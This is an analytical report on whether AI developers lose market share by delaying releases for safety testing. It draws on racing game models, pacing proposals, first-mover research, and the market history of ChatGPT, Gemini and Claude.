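Delaying alone might cost a developer less than it seems to if the delay persuades rivals to slow down too. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University modeled companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better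 off. Presumably competitors have less need to hurry when a rival is less likely to beat them.

In Gan's model, when one of three developers slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main example is exactly at this threshold, so a slight slowdown initially has no effect on the others. A company that hopes its rivals will follow its slowdown would need to know how much they value winning, which it can only guess.

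Rivals would also have to believe a company's pledge to wait. A pledge that the company can rewrite whenever competition gets harder is a weak commitment, and Anthropic's experience with its own pause promise probably makes rivals more sceptical of the next one.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when companies would slow down without a rule requiring it. In their game, two firms choose how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

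Take the simplest case, with two equal firms that start level with safety and a constant disaster risk λ if they get ahead of it. With a discount rate r, the value of each firm, as a multiple of its current profit, is

- both keep to the speed of safety: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Both firms do better by keeping to the speed of safety when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, they gain from slowing down together once the risk of disaster exceeds 5% a year.

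Either firm could still be tempted to go ahead alone, because it would gain profit at its rival's expense. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms always race, and that at high risk only restraint is stable. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A public promise could therefore affect the outcome even if nobody can enforce it.

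Tan (2026) is much more pessimistic, concluding in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a huge potential catastrophe doesn't make anyone wait. In his model, the winner takes the whole prize and a catastrophe hurts the loser as much as the winner, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. In Fudenberg and Koh's setup, firms can slow down and watch each other, both keep earning, and a leader that pauses can lower the risk for both. Frontier AI seems closer to this setup for now, since several developers sell competing models at the same time.

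In both models, though, the danger is a disaster that ruins everyone. Most faults that pre-release testing finds are smaller and would mainly embarrass a company that missed them. Its rivals might even gain customers, so they have little reason to wait for its sake.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is a serious problem for slowing down research but less so for delaying releases, because rivals learn of a launch the same day.

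### Proposals to make developers wait together

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it by September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI, but did not ask for a delay now. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

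In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then jointly limit the rate of progress, and agreements with authoritarian governments would come last. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can resemble a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

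By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that included a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this limit and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Anthropic is thus willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if everyone had to wait.

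This waiting period restricts what a developer can do with a new model internally, but the developer could presumably still sell the model to customers in the meantime. The main cost would come later, if the wait delayed the next model. Amodei's other proposals could delay a launch directly. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside groups, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Under these rules, developers could not train or release models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

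The White House has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The companies say it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

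Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. In the model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. That leaves none to serve customers, which no real company could afford, so Gan probably overstates this response.

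The accord may affect release dates more than research. If all the signatories wait for outside auditors before they launch, each loses some time to testing without falling behind the others. But without a minimum length for the audits, a company in a hurry could settle for an audit of a few days.

### China, enforcement and the protection of incumbents

Even if all American developers delay, the delay could be much less widely shared than it looks, because developers outside the United States might not wait. David Sacks worries that American companies would be waiting while their Chinese rivals were not. The American companies would probably lose their most price-sensitive customers first.

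How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the United States could spend two months on a review and still keep its lead, and he agrees with Amodei that it also has other ways to hold China back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up more of the lead than a single review would, because it would apply again to each much stronger model. Developers could, however, keep working with their older models during each wait.

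Enforcement is a problem even among American companies. Gan notes that a developer gains the most from secretly speeding up when everyone else complies. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible" and that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk later responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, but praising a plan doesn't commit him to following it. Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the main way to verify that companies keep their promises, and points out that bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Evaluators would help only if they had enough access to notice a violation and somebody had the power to punish it.

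Critics also suspect that common rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He questions whether the industry should police itself. Bueno de Mesquita suggests a different motive, that companies may support rules for everyone because this relieves the pressure to cut back on safety. Both explanations predict that a leading developer will call for regulation, so the call is poor evidence for either.

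Which companies a rule helps depends on its design. A fixed waiting period delays every company by the same amount, so the leader stays ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the leader pauses until the company behind it catches up, and so loses its advantage. Amodei's 60 to 90 days are closer to the fixed wait.

The models also partly support the critics, because they imply that having fewer competitors is better. Gan finds that two racing developers would take about 28 months instead of 18, with a 53% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. Neither model counts what customers might lose through higher prices. A delay shared by all developers costs them little partly because their customers have no better alternative. Those customers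 wait longer for better models and for the price cuts that a rival's launch might have brought.

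## What business research says about being first

In his release-timing game, Qi had to assume how much market share a developer gains by releasing first. Business researchers have tried since the 1970s to measure first-mover advantages, which are lasting gains in share or profit from entering a market before rivals. They have mostly studied ordinary products such as detergent, razors and prescription drugs. Early studies suggested large advantages, but later researchers found that much of the apparent advantage came from leaving failed pioneers out of the data.

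### Why being first can help or hurt

Askell and colleagues list three advantages of early entry: a technological lead, access to scarce resources, and customers who find it hard to leave. These come from Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A pioneer's lead may also come from experience, which lowers its costs, and customers may stay because they have trained staff or bought equipment to suit its product. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998) added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it.

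Followers also have advantages. They can copy the pioneer's research, sell to buyers whom the pioneer has already taught to want the product, and adopt newer technology from the start. The pioneer may be slow to respond, partly because an improved product would take sales from its existing one. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites 1981 research by Edwin Mansfield showing that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer. They copied 60% of such innovations within four years.

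Lieberman and Montgomery advise readers to be suspicious of any claimed first-mover advantage that lacks a plausible mechanism. Three weeks is a short time to win a patent, learn a better production method or corner the supply of chips. The main risk of a three-week delay is therefore that customers will choose a rival during that time and then find it hard to leave.

### The early measurements

In a 1985 study, William Robinson and Claes Fornell compared the market shares of a sample of 371 consumer-goods businesses from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own business units, including whether each had been one of the pioneers in its market. Pioneers held 29% of their markets on average, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%, according to the summary by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993).

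Glen Urban and colleagues (1986), in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, found a similar pattern among 82 brands in 24 consumer product categories. They fitted an equation that predicts a brand's market share from its order of entry, the time between entries, its advertising and its positioning, then tested it on 47 brands in 12 other categories. The equation predicts that the second brand to enter will get 71% of the pioneer's share, and the third 58%.

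Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban (1995), in *Order of Market Entry*, reduced this to a simple rule for packaged consumer goods and anti-ulcer drugs:

share of the nth brand ≈ share of the first brand / √n.

In a market with only two brands, the first would get 1 / (1 + 1/√2), or about 59%. That is very close to the 60% share that makes firms release much earlier in Qi's game. So Qi's assumption would be reasonable for a packaged good whose pioneer survived, though many pioneers don't survive.

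### Survivor bias

PIMS and the database that Urban and colleagues used covered only companies that were still around, a problem called survivor bias. If a pioneer went bankrupt, nobody was left to describe the business, so the average didn't include its market share of zero.

Golder and Tellis avoided the problem by relying on accounts written while each market was young. They used 450 articles and 125 books to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and calculated detailed results for 36 of them. They began with 17 fairly recent consumer categories. The results surprised them, so they added 12 categories from a magazine's list of long-lasting market leaders and seven with famous pioneers, which should have made pioneers look better.

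Even so, 47% of the pioneers had failed, meaning the brand had stopped selling in the category under its original name. Pioneers had a mean market share of 10% when failures were counted as zero and 19% when they were excluded. Survivor bias therefore explains about half of the gap between the 10% and the roughly 30% in the earlier studies.

Much of the other half probably comes from mistakes about who was first. About 52% of the businesses in PIMS called themselves pioneers, including some that competed directly with each other. Urban and colleagues treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Golder and Tellis found that Trommer's Red Letter was on sale 14 years earlier.

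Golder and Tellis also tracked early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. On average, these companies entered the market 13 years after the pioneer.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Mean market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market when studied | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders' 28% is almost exactly the share that the surveys reported for pioneers. Managers at a successful early leader may easily believe that their company was first in the market.

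The table is biased in favor of early leaders, because a company had to succeed to be counted as one. It leaves out the firms that entered late and failed, so it doesn't show that a company should wait 13 years.

The results also depend on what counts as a market. Golder and Tellis call Xerox a follower because 3M and others were already selling copiers when it entered. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they consider a separate market. The same problem arises with AI, because a developer could describe almost any new model as the first of some kind.

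Pioneers may also do well because strong companies tend to get to market first. Robinson and Fornell's 29% is a plain average. When they adjusted for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the effect of pioneering became slightly negative, though not statistically significant. But if being first helped a company build a better product, adjusting for quality also removes part of the benefit of being first.

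### Profits over the long run

Market share can overstate the benefit of being first because a pioneer may spend heavily to win it. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003), William Boulding and Markus Christen measured the profits of business units selling consumer and industrial goods. Pioneers had an advantage with customers but a larger cost disadvantage. They were more profitable than later entrants for about the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. They did best when they had patents and a strong market position, and when customers learned little about the alternatives.

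Boulding and Christen describe being first as a long-term disadvantage, but a company might still prefer it because the disadvantage appears only after about 13 years. If profits arrived evenly forever, those 13 years would supply about 70% of their present value at a discount rate of 10%. Companies have been selling frontier models for much less time than that, so the finding gives an AI developer little reason to worry less about falling behind in the next two or three years.

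In 1997, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined research methods and found that studies that measured success by market share were far more likely to find an advantage for pioneers. When they excluded that measure and avoided several other questionable design choices, they found no evidence of an advantage, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Lieberman told the magazine that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he thinks being first is better in some circumstances.

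Other evidence does favor being early, and some of it comes from products that are very easy to copy. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Richard Makadok's 1998 study of money market funds, in which the first fund of a type had an average market share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. Rivals can copy such funds quickly, so easy imitation doesn't always remove the benefit of being early. That is a reason for caution about the argument that AI developers can wait without losing much because their models are so similar.

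Executives seem to believe in first-mover advantage more firmly than the evidence justifies. *Believing in First Mover Advantage* (2007), which tries to explain why the idea is popular, cites Boulding and Christen's observation that managers often take costly actions because they think being first is valuable.

### Markets that move fast

In 2005, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla tried to explain why studies of pioneers disagreed so much. They reviewed earlier research and more than 30 cases, according to Strategic Management Insight's *First Mover Advantage Explained*, and concluded that whether a pioneer succeeds depends heavily on how fast the technology improves and the market grows.

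If the technology and the market both change slowly, a pioneer has years to build its brand and production before anyone offers something better. Fast technical progress lets a newcomer overtake the pioneer's product. Fast market growth may bring in more new customers than the pioneer can serve, and rivals can pick up the rest. A lasting advantage is least likely when the technology and the market both move fast, as they do in frontier AI.

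Other researchers' data fit this explanation fairly well. In Golder and Tellis's sample, 67% of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28% in nondurable goods, and they attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann and colleagues, 2002) compared 36 product categories and found that pioneers had smaller shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and better where buyers wanted variety.

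AI models sell partly on quality that customers can agree about. If a later model fixes more software bugs than an earlier one at the same price, most programmers will agree that it is better, and it can win them as customers. People disagree more about a chatbot's tone or style, so an early favourite may be more likely to keep customers who choose on those grounds.

Constantinos Markides and Paul Geroski, whom Askell and colleagues cite on the benefits of moving late, advise large companies to let small firms create radically new markets, then enter just as buyers and producers are settling on one basic design. By then, other companies have paid for the failed experiments, and a large company can use its money, brand and sales force to take over the market. Gregory Carpenter similarly says in Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* that pioneers often lack the money to win the competition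 they have started.

Entering a new market second suits Google better than a start-up that is short of cash. But even for Google, the case for doing so does not extend to releasing each new model second.

### New generations of an existing product

Most model releases are upgrades for a market that already exists, so research on successive generations of a product is a closer match. The strongest evidence for speed comes from memory chips. Samsung was repeatedly first with new generations of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. According to Lieberman and Montgomery's summary, Shin and Jang found that Samsung earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it dominated the market and faced little price competition. It then put those profits into developing the next generation.

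This is very similar to Dean Ball's earning window. It suggests that being first with an upgrade can be valuable even if the advantage doesn't last, because the early profits help pay for the next upgrade. But Samsung earned those profits while it had few rivals. A frontier developer whose new model is no better than models already on sale would have no such period to lose. A developer well ahead of its rivals could launch three weeks late and still have the market largely to itself, although for a shorter time if a rival still launched on its original date.

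Samsung also had unusual technical skill, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from timing. It might have earned good profits as a close second.

Jaime Gomez, Gianvito Lanzolla and Juan Maicas studied the move from 2G to 3G mobile networks in Europe. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the companies that had pioneered 2G lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived. If AI works the same way, a developer that loses one round because of testing can recover in the next. Mobile generations last far longer than AI models, though, so 2G's pioneers had years of extra profit before they lost their lead.

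A new generation of technology can also arrive too early. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied the machines that print circuit patterns onto chips. Companies that pioneered a new generation of machines did badly when other suppliers were still having trouble with the masks and light-sensitive coatings the machines needed. This is probably less of a problem for AI, because a customer's existing software can often use a new model with few changes. A developer without enough servers to run its new model would face a problem more like that of the chip-machine companies.

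Being first with a new generation may not be profitable. *Disruptive Technologies* (1998) presents a mathematical model in which an established company and a newcomer compete to launch the next generation of an information technology product. The newcomer can win with only a moderate advantage in capability if customers respond more strongly to its product, but it may have to sell at a loss to do so. A developer's willingness to compete for an early launch is therefore poor evidence of what the launch will earn.

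### What three weeks could be worth

Most of this research compares companies that entered a market years apart. Even in markets that began after the Second World War, the early leaders Golder and Tellis studied entered an average of five years after the pioneers. When Lieberman tried to study internet companies, he faced the question of whether a firm that entered two days after another was also a first mover, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Researchers often group companies that enter at nearly the same time. They would probably count two developers that launched three weeks apart as joint pioneers, so their results can't show what the three-week lead was worth.

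Studies of lead time, the gap between one entry and the next, bear more directly on delay. In *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, Huff and Robinson (1994) examined 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods and found that a longer lead gave the pioneer a larger market share advantage. Second entrants needed more than two decades to eliminate that advantage. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage*, Brown and Lattin (1994) argue that a brand's advantage depends on how long it has been on sale as well as when it entered relative to its rivals.

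This is evidence against Qi's rule that a firm gets the same share whether it leads by a day or a year. However, Urban and colleagues included the time between entries in their equation and list only order of entry, advertising and positioning as having significant effects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a five-year lead in an ordinary market gives the pioneer 12 extra percentage points of market share, and that this advantage builds up evenly. A three-week lead would then add about 0.14 of a point. On these assumptions, a developer that gave up a three-week lead for safety testing would lose almost no lasting market share.

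But five years may matter because it is a large part of a product's life. A five-year lead is a quarter of the life of a product that lasts 20 years, just as a three-week lead is a quarter of the life of an AI model that competes for 12 weeks. If the advantage depends on this fraction rather than on calendar time, three weeks could also be worth 12 points, though perhaps only until the next model appears. The studies don't show whether the fraction or the calendar time matters, because none of them covers products that companies replace every few months.

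Rivals have become faster at entering new markets. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort studied 46 major innovations and found that competitors took almost 33 years on average to enter a new market at the start of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. Faster entry leaves any one company less time to build an advantage, but it also makes a rival more likely to launch during a short delay.

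Askell and colleagues expect a first-mover advantage in AI to be larger if late developers can't catch up quickly, especially after a sudden jump in what AI can do. They also cite research suggesting that in races without a finish line, one company tends to get far ahead. Delaying a model just before such a jump could therefore set a developer back much more than delaying an ordinary upgrade, and a developer can't learn from the history of detergent and light beer which of the two it is facing.

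The developer with the best researchers may both finish first and sell the most, so launch dates and sales figures alone wouldn't be a good measure of the advantage of going first. In 2023, Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok instead proposed comparing a pioneer's results with how the same company would have done if it hadn't gone first. For a safety delay, that means estimating what the same model would have earned if its developer had released it a few weeks earlier.

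## How ChatGPT gained its early lead and how far the lead lasted

In the summer of 2022, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic finished training a chatbot and decided not to release it. Google also had a chatbot. Nobody can know what would have happened if either company had released first, but four years of user counts and sales show how long OpenAI kept its lead and where competitors caught up.

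### Two companies that waited

Anthropic then had about 50 employees, who were in awe of the new model, which they named Claude, according to Perrigo's TIME profile *Inside Anthropic*. Dario Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing because he feared that a launch would set off a race to build more dangerous systems. He later gave the same reason on a podcast, NDTV reported, and called the decision "very commercially expensive". He added: "We probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that." He thinks the world probably gained a few months in return.

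Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. Amodei has some reason to stress the sacrifice, since many people in AI safety took the decision as proof that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. He told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so the wait lasted at least six months. Only the delay before ChatGPT's launch could have deprived Anthropic of the chance to open the market. Amodei says the company felt free to release Claude once OpenAI had started the race, but it took more than three months to do so. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time building a product and finding servers, which it would have had to do anyway.

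Claude also probably would not have had ChatGPT's success. OpenAI was larger and had signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft years earlier, while Anthropic was a new company that few people had heard of. OpenAI was holding back a stronger model too. When it launched ChatGPT, it was partway through about six months of testing on GPT-4. It could wait to release GPT-4 because it had a weaker model that people wanted to use.

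At a company meeting in December 2022, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with its chatbot, LaMDA, "considering we've had LaMDA for a while". Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* explains that Google was worried the system would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. People use Google's search engine because they trust its results, so a chatbot that made things up could have damaged Google's far larger search business.

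Dean also said that Google wanted to put such models into real products, so the company was postponing a launch rather than ruling one out. But LaMDA is a weaker example of a testing delay than Claude, because Google was not waiting for a particular test to end. Google soon decided that waiting was the greater risk. It declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of search, as Goldman (2025) recalls in Fortune. Google then rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, and Alphabet's shares fell after Bard made a mistake in its first promotional material.

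The threat to search has so far been milder than Pichai feared. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* estimates that Google's share of all searching, including questions people ask chatbots, fell from 89% in 2023 to 71% at the end of 2025, but visits to search engines did not fall over that period. ChatGPT mostly added a new kind of use that Google might have captured if it had released LaMDA. Graphite is a marketing agency, and its chief executive, who wrote the study, acknowledges a financial interest in showing that both search and AI are large.

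### The launch and the growth that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on November 30, 2022. Within two months it was the fastest-growing consumer app in history, according to Graphite. The table gives user counts that OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have announced since then. The July and September 2026 counts appear in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

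| Date | Product | Users | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT | 100 million | Weekly |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT | Over 800 million | Weekly |
| October 2025 | Gemini app | 650 million | Monthly |
| July 2026 | Gemini app | 950 million | Monthly |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly |
| October 2026 | Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Monthly |

These figures understate the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, which Google called Bard until February 2024, because they count ChatGPT's users weekly and Gemini's monthly. Someone who opens ChatGPT once in October counts in only one of that month's weekly totals, so ChatGPT's monthly total must be higher than its weekly one, perhaps by a lot.

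OpenAI's head start also came from its iPhone app, which it released in May 2023. Google followed with Gemini in February 2024, and Anthropic with Claude in May 2024. Graphite estimates that 83% of the world's chatbot use is in mobile apps. Anthropic went a year without an iPhone app while OpenAI had one, longer than it had held back the original Claude. It may have lost more consumers because of that gap than because of the safety testing.

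Launching early was not enough to win users either. Perplexity, a chatbot built for search, opened its website in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT. By the rule of thumb for detergents and ulcer drugs, the second brand to enter should get about 71% of the pioneer's share. In October 2026, Perplexity had 0.8% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots and ChatGPT had 56.6%, so Perplexity's share was about 1.4% of ChatGPT's.

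Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude both opened to the public in March 2023. By October 2025, Gemini had six times as many web visits as Claude, so the launch date can't explain the difference. Google could promote its chatbot to people who already used its search engine and phones, and Anthropic had no such audience.

### How the lead shrank

Momentic has the most useful long series, based on estimates by the web-traffic company Similarweb. The series measures each chatbot's share of worldwide web visits to the same seven chatbots.

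| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| July 2026 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |

ChatGPT's share was still about 78% in August 2025, 33 months after its launch. It then fell more than 24 points in nine months, to a low of 53.7% in May 2026, and has since recovered a little. ChatGPT had about eight times as many visits as Gemini in August 2025, slightly less than twice as many in May 2026, and 2.3 times as many by October.

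ChatGPT lost this share while its traffic barely changed. It had 6.17 billion visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later, while the total for all seven chatbots grew by 27%. Gemini gained about 1.5 billion monthly visits over the year and Claude about 1 billion. ChatGPT's early lead seems to have helped it keep its existing use, but it did not bring in the new use. The totals don't show how many people started or stopped using each chatbot.

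Other ways of counting produce very different estimates. Graphite, which counts sessions on mobile apps as well as websites, estimates that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 and that no rival had more than 10% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). But Sensor Tower (2026) counted unique users of apps and websites and found that ChatGPT's share fell below 50% in March 2026.

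Both could be roughly right. Someone who opens ChatGPT 30 times a month and Gemini twice counts as one user of each, but accounts for 15 times as many ChatGPT sessions. ChatGPT's users do seem to visit more often. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they averaged 11.9 web visits a month, compared with 8.6 for Claude's users. Similarweb attributes the gap to how long ChatGPT's users have had the product. Graphite's method probably also overstates ChatGPT's share. A web visit continues until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, but app sessions have no such rule, so several quick looks at a phone can count separately.

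All these measures exclude the Gemini features inside Google's search engine and office software. ChatGPT is still the largest chatbot on every measure, but it has most of the market on only some of them.

OpenAI still had about two-thirds of web visits when Sam Altman declared his own "code red" in a memo to staff on December 1, 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3. He asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told employees to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The priorities were speed, reliability and personalization, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). ChatGPT's share kept falling for another five months. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have fallen further without the memo, or how much the postponed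 projects would have earned.

### Why Google could catch up

Gemini's gains came mostly from Google's existing distribution through search, Android phones and office software, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* mentions phone notifications that led people from a search into a Gemini chat. A start-up that releases its chatbot late can't promote it through widely used products like these.

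But distribution doesn't guarantee success. Microsoft could promote Copilot through Windows and Office, yet Copilot's share of web visits barely moved in the year to May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). By October it was 0.7%, although that figure excludes people who use Copilot inside Microsoft's other software. Google also had a much better model by the end of 2025 than at Bard's launch. It is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the phones and the search engine, because Google improved the model and promoted it more heavily at the same time.

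Google still recovered slowly. Two and a half years after Bard opened to the public, Gemini had less than a tenth of web visits. If Google's caution in 2022 caused even part of that gap, Google lost years of consumer use by waiting, though it was rich enough to catch up later.

### Consumers and businesses

Anthropic had a good model long before many consumers used it. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable system available to the public, according to Perrigo. Almost a year later, Claude had 1.4% of web visits. Evidently a better model wasn't enough to make most consumers switch, or they never heard about it.

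Claude's web traffic more than doubled between February and March 2026. Rijo reports that its mobile apps had 157 million monthly users in August 2026, up from 9.1 million a year earlier, and that almost none of its web traffic came from advertising. But Claude remains far behind ChatGPT and Gemini. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini.

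Among businesses, Anthropic now leads OpenAI. It passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic also receives 55% of what companies spend on building language models into their own software, nearly twice OpenAI's share, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). That estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and it misses much of what Google sells to businesses as part of larger packages. But Anthropic also had higher revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion.

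Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time in late May 2026, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). It had been worth $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its valuation was about $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI's latest target valuation for a private funding round was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

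The Next Web attributes Anthropic's growth largely to business demand for Claude's coding ability. Programmers probably choose largely on quality, and Bohlmann and colleagues found that pioneers do worse with buyers who choose this way. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026) found that Claude's users tend to visit GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites for programmers, while ChatGPT's tend to visit YouTube and Instagram.

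Pejic has another explanation, that OpenAI made a mistake by putting consumers ahead of businesses. If so, Anthropic did not have to overcome a pioneer's advantage in the business market, because OpenAI wasn't defending that market very hard. Losing the consumer market may have pushed Anthropic toward businesses, though this is a guess. Either way, the consumer market, which Amodei thinks he gave up, has so far brought in less money than the business market, which Anthropic won. The wait may still have cost Anthropic money, because it might have won both markets, and OpenAI's consumer business could still become much more profitable. According to Similarweb, about 26% of ChatGPT's responses now contain an advertisement.

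Anthropic is also a survivor, like the successful pioneers in the early business studies, so its recovery can't show how risky the wait was at the time. The public would be less likely to hear about a start-up that held back a chatbot in 2022 and then ran out of money.

### A new product and a new version

ChatGPT introduced most of its users to a kind of product they had never tried. It was free and easy to use, and for more than three years its name was practically another word for generative AI, as Similarweb puts it. A company can gain these advantages only once, so the history of 2022 suggests that a few months can matter enormously just before a new market opens. It is much weaker evidence of how much a developer loses by delaying the next version of a chatbot that people already use.

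A developer may not recognize the first situation. Anthropic's employees knew that Claude was impressive, but nobody in the summer of 2022 could have known that a free chatbot would have 100 million weekly users the following year. Agents that do a day's work unaided, or a product nobody has thought of yet, could open another market in the same way.

October 2026 is a rough example of the ordinary case. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released three new models between September 22 and October 7. According to Momentic, Claude's web visits rose by 24% in October, and its share rose by 1.9 points. ChatGPT's visits rose by 2%, but its share fell by 0.8 points.

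If OpenAI's delay caused all of that drop, it reduced ChatGPT's visits for the month by about 85 million, or 1.4%. Visits had grown by 4% in October of the previous year, and compared with that growth rate the shortfall is about 2%. The true effect could easily be smaller, because Claude was already growing quickly and its new models would have attracted users even if OpenAI had released one too. OpenAI also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26.

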